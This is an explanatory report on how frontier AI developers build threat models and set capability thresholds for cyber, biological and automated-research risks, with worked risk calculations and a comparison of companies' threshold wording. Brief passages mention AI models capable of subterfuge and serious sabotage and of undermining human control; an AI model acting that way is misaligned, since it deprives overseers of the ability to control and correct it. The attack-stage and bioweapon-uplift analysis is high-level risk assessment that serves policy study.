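Developers cannot model every possible harm, so they must choose which ones to model. Meta requires a plausible causal path to the harm, at least part of which it can simulate. The harm must also be catastrophic, impossible to cause in the same way with existing tools but without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The Frontier Model Forum lists much the same features. Anthropic gives priority to harms that are both large and likely. It also considers whether AI plays a clear role in them, whether the scenario makes sense in light of history, and how much early warning there would be.

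These criteria favour sudden disasters that a developer can simulate in a test. Meta accepts that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually and leaves them to its other safety processes. For example, people might come to rely on AI so heavily that they slowly lose the ability to supervise it. Meta lists this as an emerging concern that its threat models do not yet cover.

According to the Forum, all its members' frameworks cover at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour. xAI's framework covers all three and adds harmful manipulation, following the European Union's code of practice.

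The most surprising gap is in Anthropic's policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. The July 2026 version, still current in December, has thresholds for known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Yet in April 2026 the company restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document of that name, Anthropic published its evidence and launched Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. It held back general release until the safeguards for a later model, Claude Fable 5, were ready. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which is available only by invitation, but blocks a broader range of requests.

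Anthropic thus did roughly what an if-then rule would have required, though it had not written down the condition that would trigger one. The episode shows that a company may act on a danger its framework leaves out. But nobody outside Anthropic could have used the policy to predict how much hacking ability would prompt a restriction, or what would have to be in place before a wider release. A company under more commercial pressure might not have acted. By contrast, when OpenAI held back work on Astra, it was applying a cyber threshold it had already published.

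Anthropic's February report offers one possible reason for the gap. It gives priority to biological weapons partly because robust defences are harder to build against them than against cyberattacks. The company also deals with cyber misuse through its usage policy, which it has extended to cover new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. But Anthropic's own proposal for government regulation lists offensive cyber operations among the catastrophic risks that developers should have to address. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but still finds it odd to exclude them, and after Mythos Preview it is hard to disagree with him.

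### Where threat models fail

The most basic way a threat model can fail is by leaving out the path that the harm actually takes. Meta admits that there may always be "unknown unknowns". In its August report, Anthropic argues that the risk from misalignment is low partly because "Threat modeling is sufficient", a claim Mowshowitz rejects. Anthropic has prepared specifically for the eight pathways on its list, so success against those eight is weak evidence that it could handle a path nobody thought of.

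Innocent mistakes may be one such path. Anthropic's February threat model included them, but the August version leaves them out, according to Mowshowitz. He thinks most of the harm in the recent incidents at OpenAI was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. A threat model that covers only intentional sabotage could miss such incidents.

The bottleneck argument can also mislead, because a model may help a little at every stage of an attack without transforming any of them. If an attack had five independent stages, each with a 50 percent chance of success, raising each chance to 60 percent would make the whole attack about two and a half times as likely to succeed. A developer watching only the hardest stage might see nothing alarming. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to look at abilities together. Meta may also test what its model can do when a user splits a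 task between it and other models. In April 2026 Meta also tightened its main standard, so that a model now counts as high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, where previously it had to "uniquely enable" one.

A model that finds software flaws helps software makers fix them as well as helping attackers exploit them, and which side benefits more depends partly on who gets access first. Meta promises to study the effect on both sides and to consider giving defenders access that other users don't get. Meta's scenario for breaking into organisations assumes typical security, so it will go out of date as security improves, probably faster than a biological threat model would.

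Outsiders could catch some of these mistakes if they could see the whole threat model, but developers keep parts of it secret. A detailed list of the steps in an attack, with the hardest ones marked, could help an attacker. Meta withholds the full lists of steps and enabling capabilities while it works out how to balance openness with security. Anthropic says it may remove material from its public risk reports to protect public safety, trade secrets and personal privacy, or to comply with the law. It promises to disclose each removal and try to explain it briefly.

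Public safety justifies withholding the details of a weapons pathway from the public, but not from every independent expert. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on material that Anthropic had not published and concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. That does not mean the risk was high, but secrecy makes such criticism difficult. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when either a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report omits information important to judging the risk, or the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

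## Putting numbers on a threat model and deriving a threshold

A threat model can show which ability matters without showing how much of it is too much. For instance, Meta lists skills that would let a model contribute to a corporate break-in, but the list doesn't show how often such break-ins would have to succeed before the risk became unacceptable. To work that out, a developer has to estimate how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do.

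### From expected harm to a threshold

The simplest model multiplies those three estimates:

- expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

Expected harm is an average over many years, so a disaster that costs $10 billion and happens once a century counts as $100 million a year. The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack fails if any essential stage of it fails:

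- chance of success = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, if stage 1 succeeded) × P(stage 3, if stages 1 and 2 succeeded), and so on

The "if" in each term matters because attackers who have already broken into a well-run network are more skilled than most, so they are more likely to get through the next stage. Multiplying each stage's success rate among all attackers would therefore underestimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

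The added risk is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. Let H(c) be the expected yearly harm when attackers can use a model of capability c, and H(0) the harm when they have no such model. If T is the risk tolerance and M is the safety margin, the capability threshold is the lowest c at which:

- H(c) − H(0) ≥ T − M

The formula does not determine T, which is a judgement about acceptable harm. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that developers eventually express this tolerance as the formula requires, as probability multiplied by severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept the probability of a described event, such as a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They also point out that the tolerance and the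 capability together determine the minimum strength of the safeguards.

### An invented example

This cyber-extortion example and its figures are invented. Without the model, criminal gangs make 200 serious attempts a year to break into companies and hold their data to ransom. One percent succeed, and each success costs $50 million, so the expected harm is 200 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $100 million a year.

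The model makes attacks cheaper to prepare, which draws in more gangs, and attempts rise to 300. The developer will tolerate $100 million a year of added harm, so the total may reach $200 million. The threshold is therefore the success rate p at which 300 × p × $50 million equals $200 million, which is about 1.3 percent. Other assumptions would move it:

| Assumption | Attempts with the model | Loss per success | Added harm allowed | Success rate at the threshold |
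|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 300 | $50 million | $100 million | 1.33% |
| Each success costs twice as much | 300 | $100 million | $100 million | 1% |
| The developer keeps half its tolerance as a margin | 300 | $50 million | $50 million | 1% |
| Attempts double | 400 | $50 million | $100 million | 1% |

One percent is also the success rate without the model. Under any of the last three assumptions, the model would reach the threshold just by increasing the number of attackers, even if none of them became more likely to succeed. A developer that tested only whether the model helps an attack succeed would miss this risk.

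In the row with the higher loss, every successful attack costs $100 million, with or without the model, so the harm without the model also doubles, to $200 million. If losses doubled only for attacks made with the model, because gangs using it went after bigger companies, the threshold would fall to 0.67 percent. The estimate of harm without the model matters just as much. If the developer wrongly believed that 2 percent of attempts succeed without the model, it would set the threshold at 2 percent and allow $200 million of added harm, twice what it meant to tolerate.

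To translate a success rate into a capability, the developer has to look at the stages of an attack. Suppose 20 percent of attempts get a foothold in the company's network, 25 percent of those get malware running undetected, 50 percent of those reach valuable data, and 40 percent of those end in a costly extortion. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 1 percent. If the model helps only with malware, it reaches the threshold when it raises that stage's success rate from 25 percent to about 33 percent. If it helps equally with all four stages, it needs to raise each rate by only about 7 percent of its starting value, for example from 20 percent to 21.5 percent, and few tests could detect a change that small.

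Expected harm can understate how much people fear a catastrophe. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster has the same expected harm as two $50 million extortions every year, but most people would fear the disaster more. Developers concerned with rare and enormous harms can leave out the last factor and compare the yearly probabilities of a harm above some fixed size. Most work on biological weapons does this.

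### Bayesian networks

The extortion example uses one fixed number for each quantity. A real developer would be unsure of all of them, and several would change together, because a model that is good at writing malware would probably also help a gang find its way around a victim's network. A Bayesian network keeps track of such connections. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should use Bayesian networks to set and monitor thresholds.

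A Bayesian network is a diagram with probabilities attached. Each node stands for something uncertain, such as the quality of attackers' phishing emails, and can take one of several states, such as "ordinary" or "expert-level". An arrow from one node to another means the first influences the second. For each node that receives arrows, the analyst fills in conditional probabilities, which give the chance of each of its states for every combination of states in the nodes that point to it.

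A small example shows how updating works. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54 percent of people clicked on links in emails from a largely automated AI phishing campaign, about the same as for emails by human experts and far above the 12 percent for traditional phishing. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker's email is equally likely to be expert-level or ordinary, and that the company's filter lets through one email in ten of either kind. The chance that an employee clicks is:

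- 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 3.3 percent

If the analyst concludes from tests of a new model that 90 percent of malicious emails will now be expert-level, the figure rises to about 5 percent. The analyst can also use the network to reason from effect to cause. If an employee has clicked, the probability that the email was expert-level rises from 50 percent to 82 percent under the original assumptions. With a larger network, an analyst could vary each input in turn to see which one changes the final risk most, and so which ability to test for or which defence to strengthen.

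Jackson and colleagues think this would improve on thresholds that treat a model as dangerous above a line and safe below it, because a developer with a working network could see the probability of intolerable harm rise as a model approached the line. Their own example maps how nodes such as "AI Linguistic Mastery" and "Technical Email Filtering" affect whether an employee opens a malicious email, and it lists evidence that could inform such nodes, but it does not produce an overall risk or a threshold. They found plenty of information for small trial networks, though combining it would take a lot of work. They also found that there is no standard method for turning AI test results into probabilities.

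Researchers in other fields have used Bayesian networks despite having little data, as with ship collisions and ecological risks, partly by filling the gaps with expert estimates. Such a network is hard to check when the event it models has never happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest several partial checks, such as whether the network would have predicted new incidents from the data available beforehand. They also warn that security companies' reports may exaggerate threats to increase sales, and that a network soon becomes obsolete if nobody revises it.

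### What a test score means for an attacker

SaferAI, a research organisation focused on AI risk management, has tried to turn test results into probabilities by asking experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot on a single stage of an attack, in which a criminal group gets malware working inside a large American company. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that the group would succeed 25 percent of the time without AI.

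The experts then considered five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 that researchers use to test AI models. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest of the five and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each puzzle, the experts imagined a model that could solve that puzzle but none harder, and estimated the criminals' chance of success with its help. They discussed their first estimates and then revised them.

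The experts put the chance of success at 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest Cybench puzzles. Only seven people answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what was asked, so the estimates for the harder puzzles come from five people.

The average also combines sharply different estimates from two groups of experts. For a puzzle that took humans about four hours, the final estimates were 55, 60 and 60 percent in one group and 33 and 33 percent in the other. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a great deal. The second thought that puzzles are tidy and isolated while real malware work is messy, and that few people know how to use a model well for it.

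Discussion brought experts' estimates closer together within each group but not between the two groups. One expert lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75 percent to 30 percent. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect which colleagues each expert happened to talk to.

In the invented extortion case, the model reached the threshold when it raised the malware stage from 25 percent to about 33 percent. In the more worried group, every final estimate was above that level for a puzzle that had taken humans 42 minutes, though one expert's estimate fell just below it for the next puzzle. In the sceptical group, nobody's estimate quite reached it, even for the four-hour puzzle. So the two groups could agree on the tolerance and every other number and still set very different thresholds.

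Murray and colleagues conclude that writing more puzzles of this kind won't help, because the experts disagree about what puzzles show. They recommend studies that measure uplift directly.

### Nine models of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a much larger project, models whole attacks rather than a single stage. It contains nine models, each with its own attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs who phish for money to state-backed spies. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The stages of an attack are tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, and the attacker must succeed at every stage included in the model.

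For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the yearly damage if AI gave attackers no real help. They drew on incident statistics and past cases, and an expert reviewed each model. They then estimated the damage at two levels of AI capability. One was the best performance as of October 2025, when AI could solve a little over half of Cybench and 12.5 percent of the tasks in BountyBench, a collection of 40 real software flaws. The other was a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both.

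Human experts supplied the estimates of AI's effect for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity in the model and each of five levels of AI ability, the nine gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. That could mean 50 sets of estimates per person. They discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then estimated everything again.

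A computer combined the experts' answers using Monte Carlo simulation. It picked one expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplied the values to get a yearly loss, then repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible losses. Jackson and colleagues present Monte Carlo simulation as an alternative to Bayesian networks and say that it typically needs established historical data. SaferAI's project shows that the two methods can be used together on experts' estimates, since each of its nine models is a Bayesian network.

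Asking people for thousands of estimates would have taken too long, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of 2025 than without it, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. The estimates generally rose again at the higher capability level. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly raised the chance of success or the damage per attack. A developer that measured only one of these factors would miss much of the risk, as in the invented extortion case.

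The two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, show a weakness in the method. In both, the estimated damage fell when attackers got AI. Claude's reasons included that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But part of the apparent drop came from the way Claude expressed uncertainty. The researchers found that it often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for the world without AI, which cut off the rare, very large losses that had pulled up the average.

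The team had estimates from both Claude and human experts for the small-business scenario, so the two can be compared directly. Claude's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the loss, were up to 70 percent lower. Because the risk model multiplies these estimates together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high when based on the experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the totals based on Claude's answers may therefore be too low.

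The human experts disagreed most about quantities, and their disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value. A few very high estimates pulled the average increase in risk outside the middle half of the simulated results.

The models make the danger look larger by assuming that attackers can use everything the AI can do, as if it had no working safeguards, and by leaving out improvements in defence. Other simplifications make it look smaller, because the models omit entirely new kinds of attack and don't cover in detail the rare disasters that could account for much of the expected harm. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They leave policymakers to set the tolerance, so the project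 provides estimates of H(c) but no threshold.

### Before, after and with safeguards

In biology, forecasters have estimated the probability of a catastrophe directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting competitions. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that probability would change under various conditions.

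| Condition | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

"Protected models" here means that companies keep the weights private and have safeguards against users who try to trick a model into helping.

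These questions follow the structure of the threshold formula, with a probability in place of expected harm. If a regulator would tolerate half a percentage point of added yearly risk, each of the two capabilities would exceed the threshold, because each adds about a full point. With both protections in place, the second would add only about a tenth of a point. Subtracting one median from another is crude, since the middle expert on one question may not be the middle expert on the next, but the survey shows how one set of questions can relate a capability to a risk tolerance and to the effect of safeguards.

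*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by GovAI, reached broadly similar figures with a simple model based on past cases, expert judgement and comparable events. In its main scenario, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. The report estimates that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The six experts and five forecasters who reviewed it gave similar median estimates, but all were very uncertain. The agreement between the two studies only modestly supports either, because they cover different events and both depend on the judgement of people in a small field.

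Most participants in the survey thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, later found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. That the experts so seriously underestimated how soon AI would do well on the test suggests caution in trusting such judgements.

Forecasters and experts overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had internet access, and the other also had several AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the outcome.

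| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, skilled forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual share who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant, and only a handful of people in either group finished all the tasks. The trial therefore can't rule out a modest benefit, and it provides little evidence about newer models. But the median predictions for the full group implied that AI would more than double the success rate, and the trial is evidence against a benefit that large. Together, the two results suggest that the weakest part of the reasoning is the link between a test on a computer and what people can do in a laboratory. A threshold that assumes a close link would be reached too early.

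The two surveys' estimates of outbreak risk are also hard to reconcile. In the earlier survey, the median expert said the risk would be 1.5 percent if AI matched the top virologists. AI then did so, yet the median in the later survey, before anyone had seen the trial's results, was still 0.3 percent. The participants and the exact questions differed, so the experts were not necessarily inconsistent. But the gap suggests that experts' estimates of the risk if something happens can be a poor guide to what they will believe once it has happened.

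Parry and colleagues' survey comes closest to deriving a real threshold from a measurable result. They asked respondents to imagine that someone repeated the trial with newer models. The median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if 50 percent did. A regulator that would tolerate half a percentage point of added risk would act when the forecast reached 0.8 percent. Interpolating linearly between the forecasts, that corresponds to a success rate of a little under 30 percent. If the regulator kept half of the tolerance as a safety margin, it would act at about 17 or 18 percent. Another trial could show whether a model had reached this capability threshold.

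### Whether the precision is false

A sceptic could say that such thresholds look far more exact than the evidence allows. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of participants put the yearly risk of a major outbreak at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, which is at least 200 times higher. The threshold just derived, by contrast, depends on whether the risk rises from 0.3 percent to 0.8 percent. People also tend to drop the caveats when they repeat precise numbers, and a manager who sees "1.33 percent" on a slide may never learn that it came from nine volunteers. A company that wants to release a model could also choose convenient inputs, such as the 2 percent starting success rate in the extortion example.

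Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers, unlike words, let experts pinpoint where they disagree. SaferAI's pilot supports this. Both groups might have signed a statement that AI would give criminals "meaningful" help without anyone noticing that one had 60 percent in mind and the other 33 percent. With numbers, the researchers could see the gap and trace it to a disagreement about hacking puzzles. Convenient inputs are also easier to catch when a company has to publish them. An outsider can ask why it assumed 2 percent, but it's much harder to show that a company was wrong to call a risk "low".

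A numerical forecast is also useful because it can be proved wrong. The forecasters had predicted a success rate of 27 percent, so the result of 5.2 percent showed them how far off they were. A prediction of "substantial uplift" would have left more room for argument. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the results and each other's forecasts, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, but the range of answers narrowed considerably. The narrower range doesn't prove that the estimates had improved, because the forecasters may have been following one another as much as the evidence.

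Using ranges partly answers the objection. Jackson and colleagues favour probability distributions because a single estimate can make people overconfident, and SaferAI's simulations also produce distributions. But ranges still depend on expert judgement, so if all the experts share a mistake, such as assuming that success on a written test carries over to the laboratory, the true value can lie outside everyone's range.

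This strongly supports publishing the estimates and the assumptions behind them, but it does not yet justify basing release decisions automatically on a calculated risk. People who want numerical thresholds now can reasonably ask developers to show the calculation. Those who think the science is too young can point out that SaferAI, which has done the most detailed work, tells readers not to rely on its exact figures. SaferAI's researchers think the models are already useful for comparisons, such as comparing stages of an attack to see which deserves more defence. Even these comparisons need care, because the estimated risk in two of their scenarios fell partly because of how Claude's ranges were expressed.

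A developer can also base its safety margin on its uncertainty. In the extortion example, if the true success rate could be 1.5 times the estimate, the developer would have to act once the estimate reached 0.89 percent to be confident of staying under 1.33 percent. But attackers already succeed 1 percent of the time without the model, so any model that brought in the extra attempts would count as possibly over the threshold, however little it helped each attacker. The developer would then have to apply safeguards or pay for a study that narrows the range.

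## Wording a threshold so that different people apply it alike

The extortion example produced a threshold of 1.33 percent, but nobody can test a model against that figure until they settle who the attackers are, what they may use and what counts as success. If the definition leaves those details out, two readers may fill them in differently.

### The parts of a definition

A complete definition has eight parts: the actor, the task, the baseline, the amount of uplift, how reliably the actor or the model must succeed, how much the model must do on its own, the tools and budget allowed, and the harm at stake.

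Suppose a developer's threshold is that a model "significantly helps people break into company networks". It tests a new model, with these invented results:

- Students break into a practice network in 8 of 20 attempts with the model, in 5 of 20 with last year's model, and in 1 of 20 with a search engine.
- Professionals succeed in 16 of 20 attempts with or without the model, but with it they need two days instead of five.
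- Working alone, the model succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts at a cost of $2,000 in computing per attempt. On a budget of $20 it never succeeds.

Ruth and Daniel, two engineers at the company, accept all of these results. Ruth thinks the model has crossed the threshold, because students succeeded 5 percent of the time with a search engine and 40 percent of the time with the model. Daniel compares the model with last year's and points out that the difference between 8 successes and 5 could easily be chance. He also thinks professionals are the attackers who matter, and their success rate did not change. Ruth replies that professionals can now carry out two and a half times as many attacks in a month.

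They also disagree about the solo attempts. Daniel thinks 3 successes out of 20 means the model can't reliably do the job. Ruth calculates that a criminal who tried ten similar companies would have about an 80 percent chance of getting into at least one, at a total cost of $20,000. Daniel then asks whether the practice network was more like a dentist's office or a hospital, and whether getting in should count if the model took nothing.

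Ruth and Daniel agree about what the model did, but they interpret the same sentence as two different thresholds, so more testing would not settle their argument.

### The thresholds in force

OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. The company still applied them in September 2026, although it had announced in August that it would revise the framework. Google's thresholds come from version 3.1 of its framework (April 2026), and Anthropic's from version 3.4 (July 2026). For Amazon, Microsoft, G42 and Magic, the table includes only the cyber thresholds, as Jackson and colleagues recorded them in January 2026.

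| Threshold | What a model must do | Actor | Baseline | Main thing left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables the actor to create known threats | Anyone with basic relevant training | Tools of 2021 | How much help is "meaningful" |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable the actor to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new biological threat with lab equipment and no human intervention | An expert, or the model itself | None stated | Success rate and budget |
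| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | None stated | Existing bottlenecks | "Reasonably hardened" |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The model itself | None stated | "Many" and "hardened" |
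| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Help as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | OpenAI's researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | How to measure the help |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time, for several months | The model itself | Progress in 2024 | "Superhuman", and what a generation is |
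| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Give uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | People with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Amount of uplift |
| Google, cyber | Give "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None stated | No generative AI | Nearly every part |
| Google, manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | None stated | No generative AI | "Substantially" |
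| Google, research acceleration | Have sped up AI progress substantially | None stated | Historical rates | "Substantially" |
| Google, research automation | Do all the work of "any team" improving AI at Google, at about the same total cost | The model itself | The human team | Whether one team is enough |
| Meta, High | "Substantially contribute" to a catastrophic threat scenario once deployed | Depends on the scenario | For cyber, a world without frontier AI | "Substantially" |
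| Meta, Critical | Substantially contribute to a scenario during development, or uniquely enable one in a deployment where Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Depends on the scenario | As above | "Uniquely" |
| Anthropic, known weapons | "Significantly help" the actor make or obtain, and use, a potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | People with basic technical training | None stated | "Significantly" |
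| Anthropic, novel weapons | Take the place of a rare specialist in developing and using a new weapon | A well-resourced team | For example, the best models of 2023 | Success rate |
| Anthropic, misaligned models | Have wide access, heavy reliance on it and enough capacity for subterfuge to make serious sabotage plausible | The model itself | None stated | "Moderate" capacity |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | The model itself | Anthropic's staff, or the pace without much help from AI | What counts as cost and as progress |
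| Amazon, cyber | Give "material uplift" that enables the actor to find valuable new flaws and automate their use | A moderately skilled person | Other public research and tools | "Material" |
| Microsoft, cyber, High | Give "meaningful uplift" with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | People with low to medium skill | None stated | "Meaningful" |
| Microsoft, cyber, Critical | Give a beginner meaningful uplift in exploiting major flaws, or enable experts to use new strategies against hardened targets | A beginner, or a well-resourced expert | None stated | "Meaningful" |
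| G42, cyber | Automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage | None stated | None stated | Which targets count |
| Magic, cyber | Make finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper, or give a student a "substantial chance" of breaking such infrastructure | An expert, or a talented undergraduate | The cost without the model | "Substantial chance" |

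Most companies describe the task, and many describe the actor, but hardly any state how often an attack must succeed. Magic comes closest to a full definition by specifying an undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Most of the others describe uplift with an adjective instead of an amount. Jackson and colleagues object to "meaningful", "material" and "significant" because a company can reinterpret such words as its models improve, so the threshold keeps moving.

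Some gaps in wording are easy to miss. Google's automation threshold refers to the work of "any team" of its AI researchers, which could mean one team or every team. A model that could replace one team might arrive long before a model that could replace them all. G42's wording covers "unsecured or secured targets", which includes every target.

Google also has two lower levels for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Whether a model is at that level therefore depends partly on how much its assessors know, so two teams with different evidence could correctly reach different conclusions about the same model. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the two levels but finds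 that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement.

The harm at stake could help readers interpret the vaguer words, but OpenAI has made this harder. Its Frontier Governance Framework and Preparedness Framework use nearly the same cyber and biological thresholds but define severe harm very differently. "Meaningful" help for an attack that kills thousands may differ from meaningful help for one that kills 51. The Frontier Governance Framework does fill one gap by naming "small organizations" as the actor in the tier that corresponds to High for cybersecurity.

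### "Many", "hardened" and "without human intervention"

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". When it placed Astra at this level, it described expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and two previously unknown flaws that the model found and used during a benchmark. One reader could say that two or three products are not many. Another could count the machines that run those products, or argue that a model able to break such well-defended software could break most other software too. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of systems the experts tried, so readers can't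 tell whether Astra succeeded on two out of two or two out of thirty. A developer could fix both problems by requiring, say, working exploits in at least five of ten products that an outside expert had named before the tests began.

A hardened system has been set up to resist attack, for instance by removing unneeded features and isolating its parts from one another. OpenAI's High threshold concerns "reasonably hardened" targets, so "hardened" alone presumably means something tougher, but the definition doesn't specify how much tougher. The word also covers different kinds of defence. A browser on a home laptop may have excellent built-in protection with nobody monitoring it, while a bank may run weaker software but employ people who would notice an intruder within the hour. A model might defeat the browser every time but never get past the bank's defences. A better definition would name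 a published security standard and specify whether human defenders are on duty.

"Without human intervention" can't be taken literally, because someone always has to choose the target, connect the tools and start the run. If the model gets stuck after six hours and an engineer restarts it, readers would disagree about whether that counts as intervention. OpenAI describes Astra in plain language as working "without a person guiding each step". This wording is looser than the threshold, since an expert who steers a model at three of fifty steps has intervened without guiding each one. The easiest fix is to list what people may do and count anything else as intervention.

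The definition also doesn't specify a budget. A petty criminal could afford to find and exploit a flaw if that took $500 of computing, but if it took $5 million, only states may be able to.

How much these gaps matter depends on whether the developer has to show that a model is below the threshold or that it has reached it. On 7 August, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Under that rule, loose wording leads to caution, since the developer has to show that the model falls short on every reasonable reading. If the developer acted only on proof that a model had reached the threshold, the same wording would let it wait until the model met the most demanding reading.

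### Replacing the staff or doubling the pace

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more quantitative than most. A model meets the threshold if it could fully substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at "competitive costs", meaning within a factor of five. If those people cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would qualify. Models would therefore meet the threshold earlier than if their costs had to equal those of the staff, which is sensible if the price of running models is likely to fall.

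The factor of five is ambiguous because the policy does not specify which costs to include. Suppose the researchers cost $1 billion a year and use another $4 billion of computing for experiments, and their replacements would need the same computing. If experiments are included, the human total is $5 billion and the limit is $25 billion. That leaves $21 billion for running the models that replace the staff, or 21 times what the staff cost. Google's version does specify "all-inclusive costs."

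Nobody is likely to test this by replacing every researcher with models, so Anthropic would have to judge it from partial evidence. The researchers' work is also changing as they hand more of it to AI, and because the threshold includes no date, it is unclear which version of the job a model must be able to do. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement avoids this problem by using researchers' own 2024 output as the baseline.

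Anthropic's threshold can also be met by "dramatic acceleration", which requires the company to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at double the rate it would otherwise expect. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. Automated research must plausibly be a substantial part of the cause, so doubling the pace just by buying more chips would not qualify.

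"Double" means two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a 9-fold gain. Yearly gains multiply, so a model developer would have to achieve a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year to meet the threshold. Someone who read "double" as twice 9, or an 18-fold gain, would consider the threshold met after only about 1.3 years' worth of normal progress.

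The example also shows how demanding the test is. If AI researchers improved the algorithms but the supply of chips kept growing threefold a year, the algorithms would have to improve 27-fold for the combined increase to reach 81-fold, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

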